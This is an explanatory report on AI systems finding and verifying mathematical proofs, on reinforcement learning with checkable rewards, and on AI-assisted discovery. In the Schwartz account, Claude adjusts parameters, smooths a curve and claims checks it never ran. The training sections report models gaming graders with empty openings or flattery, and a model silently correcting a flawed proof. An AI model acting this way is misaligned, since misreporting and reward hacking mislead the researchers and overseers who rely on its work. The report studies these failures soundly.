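The counterexample was confirmed within about a day. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map in Isabelle, another proof assistant. They also proved that their formal definition of a derivative agrees with the usual one from calculus, which guards against a formal statement having the wrong meaning.

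A geometric explanation came slightly later, on 23 July. It shows that the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve, and Gao (2026) credits it to David Speyer in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. Gao generalised the explanation to produce counterexamples in every dimension above two. The two-dimensional case is still open, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) notes.

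According to Ramos and colleagues, Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew in the announcement with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. A computer can test any proposed map almost instantly, so a search guided by such a test could in principle have found this one. The arithmetic above confirms the answer but doesn't show whether Claude used such a test along the way.

### The unit distance problem: a counterexample that needs a proof

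Some counterexamples are harder to check. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero it eventually stays below n to the power 1 + ε. One of OpenAI's models disproved the conjecture in 2026. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* notes that the conjecture was on a list of the ten most important Erdős problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom had posted in April, shortly before the result.

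A computer can count the unit distances in any given arrangement of points, but no single arrangement can disprove Erdős's conjecture, which is about how the count grows as the number of points increases without limit. A disproof has to describe arrangements with ever more points and prove that their counts grow faster than the conjecture allows. A program search might find promising arrangements, but their scores could not prove this, so somebody has to check a proof.

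### Proofs found in prose and formalised afterwards

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in areas including geometry, coding theory and cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its model Astra found the solutions, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the price of a model OpenAI already sold.

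OpenAI's best-known mathematical claim followed the same order on a larger scale. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that solutions stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI announced a proof of C and D on 8 September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force pushes it, and it forms a narrowing vortex that spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite.

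The proof came from a group of about 10,000 AI agents working at the same time, each a copy of a model that can use tools and message other agents. OpenAI gave groups different versions of the problem, with some trying to prove smoothness and others looking for a breakdown. After a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. It also used its coding system, Codex, to pass the most useful ideas from each group to other groups. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the Lean version and verify it.

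The formal check has given mathematicians confidence that the theorem is true, according to Quanta Magazine. The prize rules permit an outside force, but some mathematicians object that allowing one sidesteps the question most of them had in mind. In October, the institute that awards the prize had not yet ruled, according to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?*. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

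Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on related equations, used Lean more cautiously. According to Computational Complexity, he released three results whose proofs Lean had verified and held back a fourth because its verification had not finished.

#### When the formal proof differs from the written one

A Lean version of a proof can be correct while the written proof is wrong, so Lean's acceptance of the former doesn't show that the latter is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra for a Lean version of a faulty proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

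Bastounis and colleagues found two main kinds of mismatch between the paper and the Lean code in the Navier–Stokes work. In one lemma, the paper bounds the derivatives of a solution up to order m using derivatives of the input up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives of the input up to order m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite series. Elsewhere, the paper bounds the effect of pressure by one quantity, while the Lean theorem also involves a second quantity and has a different proof.

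They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters most to mathematicians who want to build on the work, because anyone who cites the paper's stronger lemma is relying on a step that the formal theorem doesn't certify.

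Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than deciding whether programs halt. This result concerns the worst case, so a careful reader can still compare one paper with one formal version, as the researchers did.

#### The October results

On 26 October OpenAI announced proofs resolving two more long-standing conjectures, along with a result in mathematical physics. The first proof concerns how waves concentrate. According to OpenAI, it also settles the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions, which is about sets that contain a needle pointing in every direction. The second disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, the models found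 the first proof on 18 October and the second on 16 October, and OpenAI had formalised each in Lean by the following day. Three computer scientists, Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams, agreed to lead an outside review of the second proof.

The physics result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. One Millennium Prize Problem is to prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part. On 10 November, five outside physicists said they were satisfied with that claim, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

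The physicists checked that the roughly million-line Lean code matches the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which had not been released when Mint reported their verdict. Because Lean checked the logic, this division of labour is a sensible way to decide whether the claim is true, but other researchers can learn little from the proof until they can read the argument.

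### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. A day later it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify assumptions. Neither total had changed by mid-October.

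Only some of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had a formal check. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts verified in Lean.

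The Lean kernel rejects mistakes such as a sign error that breaks an argument. But a model that translates a flawed proof into Lean may correct the error without flagging it, as GPT-6 Astra did with the faulty factorisation. The valid Lean proof would then establish the theorem, but the error would remain in the manuscript.

Nobody had closely examined most of the 722 manuscripts in the first day or the first fortnight, so the three withdrawals do not show that the error rate is below half a percent. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) report that an automated reviewer called OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they applied it to. This suggests that more errors remain in OpenAI's work, but it does not mean that all 11 claims fail, because some mistakes can be repaired without losing the main result.

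The release gives some idea of the model's success rate, which announcements of individual results cannot. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI had set the model to work on thousands of questions. If there were at least 2,000 and each group of results answered one of them, fewer than one in five questions led to a claim of full or partial progress. The average result used only about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, and a specialist may need far longer to check a claim than the model needs to produce it.

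### First Proof and the limits of expert review

First Proof tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions, and experts grade the answers. According to Quanta Magazine, the first round, in February 2026, gave entrants a week to work on ten problems. OpenAI notes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians who set them found solutions, and that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. An answer key would not be enough, since a valid proof may use a different argument from the official one.

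| Round | Problems solved by the best systems |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | A few of ten |
| June 2026 | Six or seven of ten |
| October 2026 | Nine of ten |

These scores, which Hindustan Times reports, are more informative than a list of successes because each is out of a fixed number of attempts. But each round had only ten problems. If the later problems were easier, the improvement would look larger than it was, and the entrants may also have spent more on computing. Still, small differences in difficulty alone can't explain a rise from a few to nine in eight months.

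Experts can grade proofs for ten problems, but their grading becomes a bottleneck at hundreds. Nie and colleagues tried to reduce this work with OSVerify. It uses a language model to search a proof for possible errors, then separately checks whether each one is real and serious. It uses no reference solutions or proof assistant, and they deliberately built it on fairly weak models. On a set of First Proof solutions, one version rejected 58% of the wrong proofs and no more than about 5% of the correct ones, so 42% of the wrong proofs would still have reached an expert.

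The same group also put OSVerify inside a problem-solving system, where it judged proofs as the system produced them. The combination helped resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a large effort to link number theory with other parts of mathematics, and human experts later confirmed the proofs. OSVerify checked proofs automatically during the search, as Lean does in AlphaProof, but it could make mistakes that the Lean kernel would not, so the experts had to provide the reliable final check.

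### Finding a proof without a machine score

If OpenAI's account is right, the model had already found the proofs for the Navier–Stokes work and the ten results from August when formalisation began, so Lean did not guide the search. In that case, machine-scored search alone cannot explain these results. This counts against the strongest form of the limit explanation, which holds that current AI needs a quick, automatic checker for the specific problem it is trying to solve.

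The evidence has some weaknesses. The account comes from the company that made the discovery, and the agents could run code, so they may have tested parts of the argument numerically. Codex and OpenAI's staff also influenced which ideas spread between the groups. But the agents could not have determined whether a long proof was complete by calculating particular cases, and much of the judgement about which lines of argument were worth pursuing must have come from the models.

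General-purpose models may have learned to recognise a good argument in ordinary prose through enough training on problems with checkable answers. AlphaProof shows how this could work on a small scale. Its network learns from Lean's checks of past proofs to estimate which unfinished proofs are promising, before Lean has accepted a proof of the current problem. If general-purpose models learned in a similar way, their discoveries would still depend on automatic checking, but that checking would have been done on other problems during training, months earlier.

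Everything needed to judge a proof is on the page, so a model can look for errors by thinking longer or by having other copies of itself read the argument. This would help less with a question like how a diet affects people, because the missing information lies outside the text.

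## Training on checkable answers, and whether the skill carries over

OpenAI's models may have learned to recognise a promising proof through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The limit explanation predicts that this training helps little with other kinds of work, so evidence that the skill transfers widely would count against that explanation.

### How the training works

Developers begin with a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text, and with a set of problems whose answers a computer can check. They then repeat four steps:

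1. The model writes several attempts at one problem. The attempts differ because the model chooses each word partly at random.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the others.
4. It adjusts the model so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

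*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematics solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. *GlyphBench* (2026), which compares training on games, mathematics and code, rewards a program only if it passes every test. Neither check covers the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still gets the full reward.

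Many developers carry out the third step with a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which calculates an *advantage* for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group is the set of attempts at the same problem, and the standard deviation measures how widely their rewards are spread. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failed one about −0.4. Training makes every word of the successful attempt more likely, including any that didn't help.

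If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction and the standard deviation are both zero. Programs usually add a tiny number to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the attempts, even if one was nearly right and the other seven were nonsense.

The chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate and n is the number of attempts.

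| Success rate of one attempt | Group of 8 | Group of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.3% |

*GlyphBench* used groups of 32 attempts, which helps with hard problems but requires four times as many attempts as groups of eight. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, which might be realistic for a major open problem, all 32 attempts will almost always fail. Developers therefore have to train on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

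The method also needs a very large number of checks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained each model for 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step, or about 1.6 million attempts per model. Yin and colleagues needed about 61,000 attempts for a smaller experiment, which took roughly three hours on one machine with eight graphics processors.

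Few kinds of practical work produce feedback on that scale. Dave Beckett, who writes about keeping online services running, points out that the report on a service failure could serve as a checker, since it records what people did and what caused the failure. But a well-run service might produce only a couple of dozen useful reports a year, and the better its engineers do their job, the fewer it produces. He concludes that this is far too few to train on.

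### Gains and losses outside the training subject

To measure transfer, researchers test a model on several subjects before and after training it on a different one. Yin and colleagues also separated the effect of the problems from the effect of the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 competition math problems with an answer key. In a separate run, they trained the same model on 5,000 open-ended requests and took the rewards from a *reward model*, a neural network trained on human preferences to predict how much people will like a response. They gave the reward model no reference answers.

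| Test (scores in %) | Before training | Mathematics with an answer key | Open-ended requests with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500: competition mathematics | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME: harder competition mathematics | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval: short programs | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2: open-ended requests | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

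Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the problems included almost no programming. It also improved the answers to open-ended requests, but by less than half as much as the reward model did. It did not improve the science score. The science test, GPQA-Diamond, has only 198 questions, so the reward model's 5.6-point advantage amounts to about 11 questions and may partly be luck.

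A model trained only on a reward model's predictions of human preferences did about as well in mathematics and programming as one trained with an answer key, except on the hardest competition problems. This casts doubt on the idea that the training works because answers are checked exactly. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about which answers are correct. Another possibility is that the small model could already do much of this mathematics, and training only had to make it reason carefully. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) cites earlier work in which even spurious rewards were enough to bring out mathematical reasoning.

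For this reason, a better mathematics score after training on something else is weak evidence of a general skill. The same 2025 study found that training on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, code and science, though more readily on the easier tests. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when the training included those tasks. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base. Training on any of four subjects raised the model's MATH500 score, but training on other subjects barely changed its scores on logic and puzzles.

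*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for mathematics, which was the best subject to train on and the hardest to improve by training on other subjects. Training on database queries slightly lowered the mathematics result. This study compared guaranteed minimum accuracies, which are more conservative than ordinary test scores, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

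Researchers also disagree about whether training on mathematics improves programming. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that it helped with puzzles but often made programming worse, whereas Yin and colleagues saw a large improvement in programming. The starting model may account for some of the difference. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but not all of its other abilities.

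Some apparent gains and losses have little to do with reasoning. When the 2025 study trained a base model on code, its scores fell on most other tests, partly because it no longer gave its answers in a form that the marking program could read. Learning the right format can also raise scores. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. The original model scored only 13% on MATH-500, largely because it ignored the required answer format. Imitating worked examples taught it the format and raised the score to 55%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%, and only this ten-point gain is good evidence of transfer from the rewards.

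Training a model to copy worked solutions can make it much worse at other subjects. Yin and colleagues also trained their small model to copy worked solutions in mathematics, and its science score fell from 43.4% to 10.1%. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics after copying solutions written by a Qwen model. Training on rewards starts from the model's own attempts, so it changes the model less and tends to preserve more of what the model could already do.

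The gains seem to depend on how similar the new task is to the old one. *REASONING GYM* (2025), which uses programs to generate puzzles, found that training on algorithmic puzzles improved performance by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. All of those tasks involve following rules through several steps. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) measured how much the mix of reasoning steps that models use differs between subjects, with zero meaning no difference. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and subjects that rely on knowledge, and 0.69 between code and those subjects. Larger models did not transfer the skill better than smaller ones.

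Training on checkable problems also improved open-ended answers, and these results count against the claim that it helps only with checkable problems. But they provide little evidence about research in biology or medicine, because the science tests have answer keys and don't require anyone to propose a new hypothesis. Yin and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues also used models of only 3 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest commercial models, whose developers rarely publish comparable before-and-after tests. *Breaking Barriers* gives some reason to doubt that size alone would change the pattern, though it too dates from 2025.

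### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers who accept that the training raises test scores still disagree about whether it teaches the model new ways of reasoning or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. To compare the two views, they often use *Pass@N*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts.

This number can fall while the ordinary score rises. For example, suppose a test has two problems, and an untrained model solves the first 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on one attempt rises from 25.5% to 47.5%. With 1,024 attempts, however, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained one would solve only the first.

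Cheng and colleagues found this pattern more often than any other, especially in mathematics. This agrees with an earlier study by Yue and colleagues (2025), the main source of the view that training only makes existing ability more reliable. On a puzzle called BoxNet, though, training on mathematics raised Qwen's success rate on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and its success rate within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly reported that longer training widened the range of problems a model could solve. The largest gains of this kind tend to come where the original model rarely succeeded.

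To see what had changed, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions before training and another 16 after, and used a language model to sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 original answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster.

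This doesn't show that the trained model invented binary search. If the original model used a strategy in 1% of its answers, there would be about an 85% chance that none of 16 answers used it. Telling a rare strategy from a new one would take far more samples, and no number of samples could prove that the original model would never have used it.

Cheng and colleagues also describe training mathematically as changing only how often a model chooses each strategy. In a simple example, the original model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and B and C work equally well on the training problems, and better than A. After long training, A disappears and the other two keep their original proportions, so B rises to 75% and C to 25%. The success rate then rises from 10% to 25% on a new problem that only C can solve, and falls to zero on one that only A can solve. This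 explains how training could produce both gains and losses on other subjects without any new strategy. But the analysis assumes a fixed initial list of strategies, so it can't show whether real training adds to the list.

Training that makes a model more reliable without giving it new abilities can still help discovery, depending on how the answers are checked. If a fast checker can test thousands of candidates, one success is enough, and a model that has lost some of its rarer strategies may be a worse choice. Without a checker, nobody can pick out the one correct answer among 1,024, so the success rate on a single attempt matters most. Training on checkable problems may therefore be most useful in fields where checking is slow, if it transfers to them at all. A chemist who can run only ten experiments would benefit greatly from a model whose suggestions work 10% of the time instead of 1%,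 even if the training had taught it no new chemistry.

### Rewards for answers without an exact checker

Developers who want to train on essays, medical advice or written proofs need another source of reward. *Rethinking Verifiability* suggests that ordinary training already partly meets this need. A model that notices a mistake and backtracks earns more reward, so training encourages it to track whether its reasoning is going well. The model still has this internal sense of correctness when there is no answer key, and developers have tried to build on it by having models grade answers.

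#### Models that grade other models

The simplest grader compares an answer with a reference and decides whether they mean the same thing. This helps where a fixed rule would fail, for example when two correct answers use different words. Yin and colleagues trained a model on questions from science, business and history, using a grader of this kind with 1.5 billion parameters. The model improved at mathematics and code about as much as it had when trained on mathematics problems graded by a fixed rule, but its science score fell from 43.4% to 38.9%, a difference of about nine questions.

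Even this easy form of grading can fail badly. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that graders often accepted a response containing only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". In one training run, the model learned to produce such openings and stopped solving the problems. Once the researchers knew of this weakness, they largely fixed it by adding examples of empty answers to the grader's training.

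Scoring answers with a reward model is harder because there is no reference answer to compare them with. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training with a reward model produced by far the best answers to open-ended requests, even after the test adjusted for length and formatting. However, the judges were also language models, so the result shows only that those models rated the answers higher. People might agree with such ratings for a helpful email, but preference is a poor guide to whether a drug works.

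Grading is even less reliable when a model assesses its own scientific work. ChemCrow, a chemistry system from 2023, gave GPT-4 access to expert tools. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChemCrow's developers found GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct results from flawed ones. GPT-4 is an old model, and later ones are much better at chemistry, but a grader still can't check an answer against an experiment that nobody has run. AI judges used to screen scientific hypotheses have the same problem.

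#### Written rubrics

A rubric breaks a judgement into smaller questions. For medical advice, these might include whether the answer mentions a dangerous interaction between two drugs and whether it tells the patient when to seek urgent help. A grader marks each item, and the reward is the weighted total. Because answers can earn partial credit, the model can still learn from a group of imperfect ones.

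Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model this way on medical and science questions. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, it scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a grader that gave each answer one overall mark. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the training and the test rewarded similar things. The improvement shows that the model learned to include what doctors look for in an answer. That is useful, but it does not establish that patients would do better.

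Models can also learn to score higher without giving better answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe answers that opened with compliments to the user or ended with praise for the answer itself. They added another rubric to penalise this. As with the flawed scores that AlphaEvolve exploited, people had to notice the problem before they could fix it, and they might miss a subtler one in a subject they know less well.

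Rubrics are also hard to write for discoveries. An expert can list what a good answer to a familiar medical question contains because the profession already knows the answer. For a new theory of a disease, the expert could give credit for a clear mechanism and a test that might refute the theory, but couldn't list the correct mechanism because no one knows it yet.

#### Models that criticise their own proofs

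DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a more elaborate method for DeepSeekMath-V2, a model released in November 2025 that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The company first trained a grader on proofs that experts had marked 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader had to describe the errors in a proof as well as give a mark. It could give a bad proof the right mark while inventing the errors, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the errors were real.

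The proof-writing model then had to write a proof and assess it. About three-quarters of its reward depended on the quality of the proof and about a quarter on the accuracy of its assessment, so it could earn some reward for identifying a mistake and more for correcting it. As the proofs improved, DeepSeek used repeated automatic grading to label new examples for the grader and eventually stopped using human marks.

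The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and, using a large amount of computing per problem, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. Before this training, DeepSeek found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to mark it correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. Rewarding honest assessment evidently helped. But the method started with experts' marks on competition problems, where mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof.

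Self-checking can fail where answers are harder to check automatically. In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the debris from particle collisions. Claude produced a professional-looking draft in three days, but it had adjusted parameters to make plots match, dropped a source of uncertainty on the grounds that it was too large, and smoothed a curve to make it look better. It also reported verifying results that it hadn't checked.

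Schwartz had GPT and Gemini, models from OpenAI and Google, check Claude's calculations. This caught many errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not. Agreement among all three was a good sign, but he still found places where they had all missed the same terms. The formula that the whole paper depended on was wrong, and it took him hours to confirm that. Once he told Claude which part to derive again, it corrected the formula. Models have improved since that work in December 2025, but the episode shows that automatic critics can make the same mistakes, so agreement among several is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

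### Choosing problems and judging what is interesting

All of these methods start after someone has posed a question. Schwartz posed one for Claude, choosing a project suitable for a second-year graduate student, with an established method and a clear end point, because he was confident that he could do it himself and check each step. He gives his more advanced students open-ended problems, where they must choose a direction, decide which approximations matter and sometimes realise that the original question was wrong.

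Schwartz's second account, *Claude-shaped science* (2026), explains how he later looked for problems that suited the model. According to NDTV Profit, he thinks most of science is unlike mathematics, where people can state a problem completely and check an answer with certainty. "Claude-shaped" problems draw on the model's wide knowledge, its skill with code and mathematics, and its speed at reading papers. With Claude, he built BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and used it to compute 30 difficult integrals in particle physics, 15 of which nobody had calculated before.

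The same kinds of equation appear in many sciences, so Schwartz asked Claude to look for other uses. In three months, the work led to 36 manuscripts in 18 fields, including genetics and linguistics. The manuscripts were still being verified in October, so they can't yet be counted as discoveries. Schwartz was a visiting researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude and published his account, although much of it is unflattering to the model.

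*The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026) describes one project on Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory, which treats the births, deaths and migration of trees as a lottery that ignores differences between species. In 2005 Rampal Etienne wrote an equation for testing the theory, but the calculation took too much computing for large forests. BootLoops made the calculation possible, and applying it to tree counts from an island in Panama indicated that the mix of species changes 4.5 times faster than the theory allows.

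Schwartz was excited and took the result to James O'Dwyer, an expert on neutral theory. The calculation impressed O'Dwyer, but he expected it not to interest many ecologists, because they already knew that neutral theory predicts slower change than real forests show. He proposed subtracting the neutral prediction from the data and studying what was left, which could reveal the effects of competition and of differences between species. This used the same calculation to address a question that ecologists wanted answered.

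An automatic checker could have confirmed the arithmetic in both versions and would have scored them equally. Schwartz says that Claude favoured old, highly cited debates, and that in almost every project outside physics, a correct result became interesting only after an expert helped steer the work. He could also recognise Claude's exaggerated claims about physics but tended to agree with it in fields he didn't know. A group without the right expert could therefore produce many correct but unimportant papers without realising it.

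Partial progress is also hard to recognise. A pass-or-fail checker gives a failed proof zero, even if it contains an idea that another mathematician could use. AlphaProof's learned estimates avoid this problem, but they require a great many completed attempts. Schwartz found Claude poor at judging its own progress. It declared success too early, misjudged how long tasks would take and worked through long calculations when it should have built a faster tool.

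#### Attempts to measure interestingness

Computer scientists have tried to score how interesting mathematical ideas are since at least the 1970s. Douglas Lenat's program AM (1976) started with about a hundred basic concepts and used more than 200 hand-written rules to develop them and rate the results. It arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. It then stopped producing worthwhile results, because rules that suited the early concepts were less useful for the later ones. Lenat chose the rules and interpreted the output, so it is hard to say how much of the judgment came from the program rather than from him.

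Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, used program search to find such rules. A language model wrote and revised small programs that rated mathematical concepts, and the researchers favoured programs that helped a search rediscover known concepts. The resulting measures did better than hand-written ones in elementary number theory and finite fields. This is an advance on AM, but scoring by rediscovery favours measures that match what mathematicians already found interesting, and it gives no credit for finding a good new concept.

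*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra et al., 2025) compared language models' ratings of how interesting mathematics problems are with ratings from ordinary volunteers and International Mathematical Olympiad competitors. Many models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting, but they did not reproduce the spread of people's opinions, and their reasons matched people's only weakly. The problems were short exercises, so good agreement on them would not show that a model can choose a research topic worth several years of work.

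#### Whether people have a better source of feedback

People have no automatic checker for taste either. Graduate students learn which problems are worth attempting from a supervisor's reactions, from referees, and from seeing years later which papers other scientists used. If people can learn from such slow and noisy signals, a machine could in principle do so too. Schwartz gives a small example from his own work. By supervising Claude through many calculations, he learned within months, without a score, when to let one continue and when to push for a better method.

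This is a good reply to the strongest form of the limit explanation, that learning requires a quick checker. It is less effective against a weaker form, which is about the amount of feedback. Schwartz learned from a few dozen projects, after decades in physics, while each training run by Cheng and colleagues used about 1.6 million attempts to improve one model at a subject it already knew. Current training methods would improve a model very little with only a few dozen verdicts that arrive years apart.

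Models can learn from the written record of what scientists later cited, repeated or abandoned, which is too large for any student to read in full. Developers could turn it into millions of training examples by asking a model to predict which of two old papers proved more influential. But citations also reflect fashion and the size of a field, and a model trained to predict them might become even more biased toward old, highly cited debates. O'Dwyer's advice was useful because he knew what ecologists had already concluded and which question they hadn't yet been able to ask.

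## Counts of discoveries by field, and why cheap checking is not enough

A list of famous results cannot show how much faster a field is moving, because people seldom announce their failures. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR therefore collected public records of progress in software security, mathematics and algorithm optimisation. Reports of security flaws had risen sharply, mathematics had probably sped up, and optimisation showed no clear change. Answers are fairly easy to check in all three fields, so something else must explain why AI has affected them so differently.

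### METR's method

METR defines a discovery as any advance in public knowledge, including a faster version of an existing algorithm. Cunningham and Rush plotted each record over time and looked for a change of slope around January 2026, which they chose as a plausible date for AI's effects to become visible. They counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI, so the counts include discoveries where AI's help went unmentioned, but a rise can also have causes other than AI.

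The study is preliminary. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain despite its checks. METR lists the study on its *Notes* page, where it labels everything "rough/unpolished". The data stop in August, before OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof and its 722 manuscripts.

### Security flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. When someone claims to have found one, the software's maintainers can often test the claim by running the attack. The vulnerability totals for 2026 passed those for 2025 well before the end of the year.

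| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 | Linked to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft's products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

At that pace, cURL would publish about 75 vulnerabilities in 2026, roughly eight times its total for 2025. Reports linked to AI make up most of the increase for cURL and OpenSSL but only a small part of it for Firefox and Microsoft. Some people who found vulnerabilities with AI may not have mentioned using it. Companies may also have searched harder by every method because they feared attackers who use AI.

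Many of the new flaws are minor. Of the 15 cURL reports linked to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. But the number of cURL flaws rated above the lowest level rose from two to 14. The security company VulnCheck found that the number of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks grew 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number published grew 45%. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it is published, so the gap may narrow.

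### Open problems in mathematics

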